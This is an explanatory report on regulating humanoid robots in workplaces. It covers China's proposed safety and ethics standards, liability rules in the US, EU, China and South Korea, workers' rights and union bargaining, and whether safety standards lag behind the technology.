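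China may introduce binding rules for humanoid robots. On 2 December 2026, 工业和信息化部's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), a notice from the industry ministry, invited comments on plans for nine mandatory standards, including ones for electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design. Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026) reports that the ethics standard would require a unique, tamper-proof code for each robot and cover the tracing of responsibility. Much of the rest of that standard concerns private data and emotional dependence, which matter more in homes than in factories. The comment period runs only from 3 to 9 December and concerns whether to start the projects, so the requirements themselves will not be ready soon.

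The nine projects belong to a much larger programme. Huanqiu's *我国首个国家级人形机器人与具身智能标准体系发布* (2026) describes a national framework from February that covers everything from components to ethics. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that in August the industry ministry proposed at least 100 key standards by 2028, including requirements for humanoids in industrial settings. A large number of standards gives the ministry many opportunities to require good supervision, but does not guarantee it.

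### Who answers for an accident

If a robot starts moving while an attendant is freeing a stuck tote, the cause could be a manufacturer's software update that stops the robot from responding to the gate signal, an integrator's wiring mistake, a manager's instruction to skip the lockout, or all three. Each company will have a reason to blame the others.

In the United States, workers' compensation normally pays injured employees regardless of fault. In exchange, they usually can't sue their employer, but they can sue the robot's maker or integrator. After Robert Williams died at the Ford plant in 1979, a jury ordered the maker of the storage system to pay his family $10 million. OSHA can also cite employers, and more than one company can be responsible at a shared site. For example, when an Agility contractor watches Digit at Schaeffler, the contractor's employer is also responsible for the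 contractor's safety.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Software counts as a product, and the maker remains liable for defects in updates under its control. A company that substantially modifies a robot outside the maker's control can become liable as if it were the maker.

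That last rule could matter to a factory that retrains a robot on its supervisors' corrections. If the maker supplies the training system and approves each new version, it will have trouble denying responsibility for the retrained robot. If the factory trains its own policy without the maker's approval and removes a speed limit to increase output, it may have taken on the maker's liability.

Responsibility is also unclear in China, according to Yu Xiuming of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, who says in Economic Information Daily's *加速产业规模化 具身智能标准持续完善* (2026) that the parties' duties are poorly defined when accidents happen or algorithms change, making it easy to shift blame. For this reason, a new life-cycle standard gives each robot a permanent identity code. The code can help identify the robot and trace its maintenance, but determining fault will also require records of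 software versions, alarms and human commands.

South Korea goes further by making some safety failures a crime. Under its Serious Accidents Punishment Act, executives can go to prison for at least a year if their neglect of safety duties causes a worker's death. Executives there therefore have a strong personal reason to ask how people approach a fallen robot, regardless of what the robot maker's contract promises.

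### What workers can demand

American workers can ask OSHA to inspect a hazard, and the law forbids employers from punishing them for it. They can refuse a task in fewer cases, generally when they reasonably fear death or serious injury, the employer has not corrected the danger, and there is no time for an inspection. An attendant told to crawl under a leaning, powered humanoid might meet those conditions, but one whose only concern is that 20 robots are too many for one person to supervise probably would not.

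European workers have broader rights to information and consultation. At a German plant such as BMW's in Leipzig, management must tell the elected works council about new technical systems while they are still being planned. The council also has a say in safety rules and in equipment that can monitor employees, which may include a humanoid with cameras. It generally can't stop the company from buying robots, but it can bargain over the conditions in which people work with them.

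Unions have used strikes to seek more than this. The best-known dispute involving humanoids is at Hyundai Motor, whose South Korean workers went on strike in July 2026. Hyundai controls Boston Dynamics, which makes the humanoid Atlas, and had announced in January that Atlas would start work at its car plant in the US state of Georgia in 2028. The Korean union responded that no such robot would enter its workplaces without an agreement between labour and management. It was concerned mainly about jobs rather than physical safety.

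Whether workers may strike over robots depends on national law. South Korean courts have tended to treat the choice of technology as a management decision. Since March 2026, an amended labour law has also allowed disputes over business decisions that affect working conditions. Replacing assembly workers with humanoids seems likely to qualify, although courts may still have to decide how direct the effect must be. The union's position is weaker in Georgia, where it does not represent the workers.

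An agreement could also cover supervision. A union might demand a maximum number of robots per person, paid practice with the hoist, a guarantee that nobody loses pay for stopping the line, or a ban on using the robots' cameras to rate employees. Bargaining is a realistic way to limit the number of robots per person, because the laws described above don't set a maximum.

### Do the rules lag behind or risk coming too early?

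Some people think the rules lag behind the technology, and the dates support them. Agility's robot Digit began commercial work in 2024, but ISO 25785-1 will probably not appear until 2028. Makers have had to decide for themselves how much protection is enough, and early versions of Digit had only a remote emergency stop. In *Statement before the Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness* (Shelton, 2026), Agility's co-founder conceded that safety "often lags behind technical ability".

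Sárosi also found that the use of key safety standards lags behind technical advances, but the finding is based on published research and is weaker evidence about factories, where customers can insist on standards. Yicai's editorial *人形机器人需要全生命周期的严规管控* (2026) calls strict rules urgent as humanoids spread, but it focuses mainly on homes and personal data. Such rules are less urgent where a robot works behind a good barrier, but become much more urgent once makers start to remove the barriers.

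Others worry instead that detailed rules would lock in an immature design. Novanta wants standards to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. As a supplier, it stands to benefit from that freedom, but its argument is sound. For example, a rule requiring every humanoid to cut its power immediately in an emergency, as the simplest emergency stops for robot arms do, would have made robots fall. E Lei likewise says that China's early standards should guide companies without restricting their choice of technology.

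The weakness of outcome rules is that somebody has to measure the outcome. A rule such as "The robot must not fall on anyone" lets makers choose the design, but is of little use until makers and inspectors agree on which floors, loads and pushes to test. Shelton favours gaining experience in controlled environments first, with industry-led standards, and says the public is owed a safety argument "backed by data". That approach can work only if people outside the company can see the data.

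A requirement to report falls, failed stops and missed detections would address much of the concern on both sides, because it would not dictate which legs, sensors or stopping methods to use. American employers already have to report deaths within 8 hours and hospital admissions within 24, but they don't have to report a humanoid falling in an empty aisle. US regulators began requiring companies to report crashes of automated cars in 2021, before settling most of the technical rules for those cars. A similar requirement for humanoids would give the committee behind ISO 25785-1 evidence from real workplaces while it can still change the draft.
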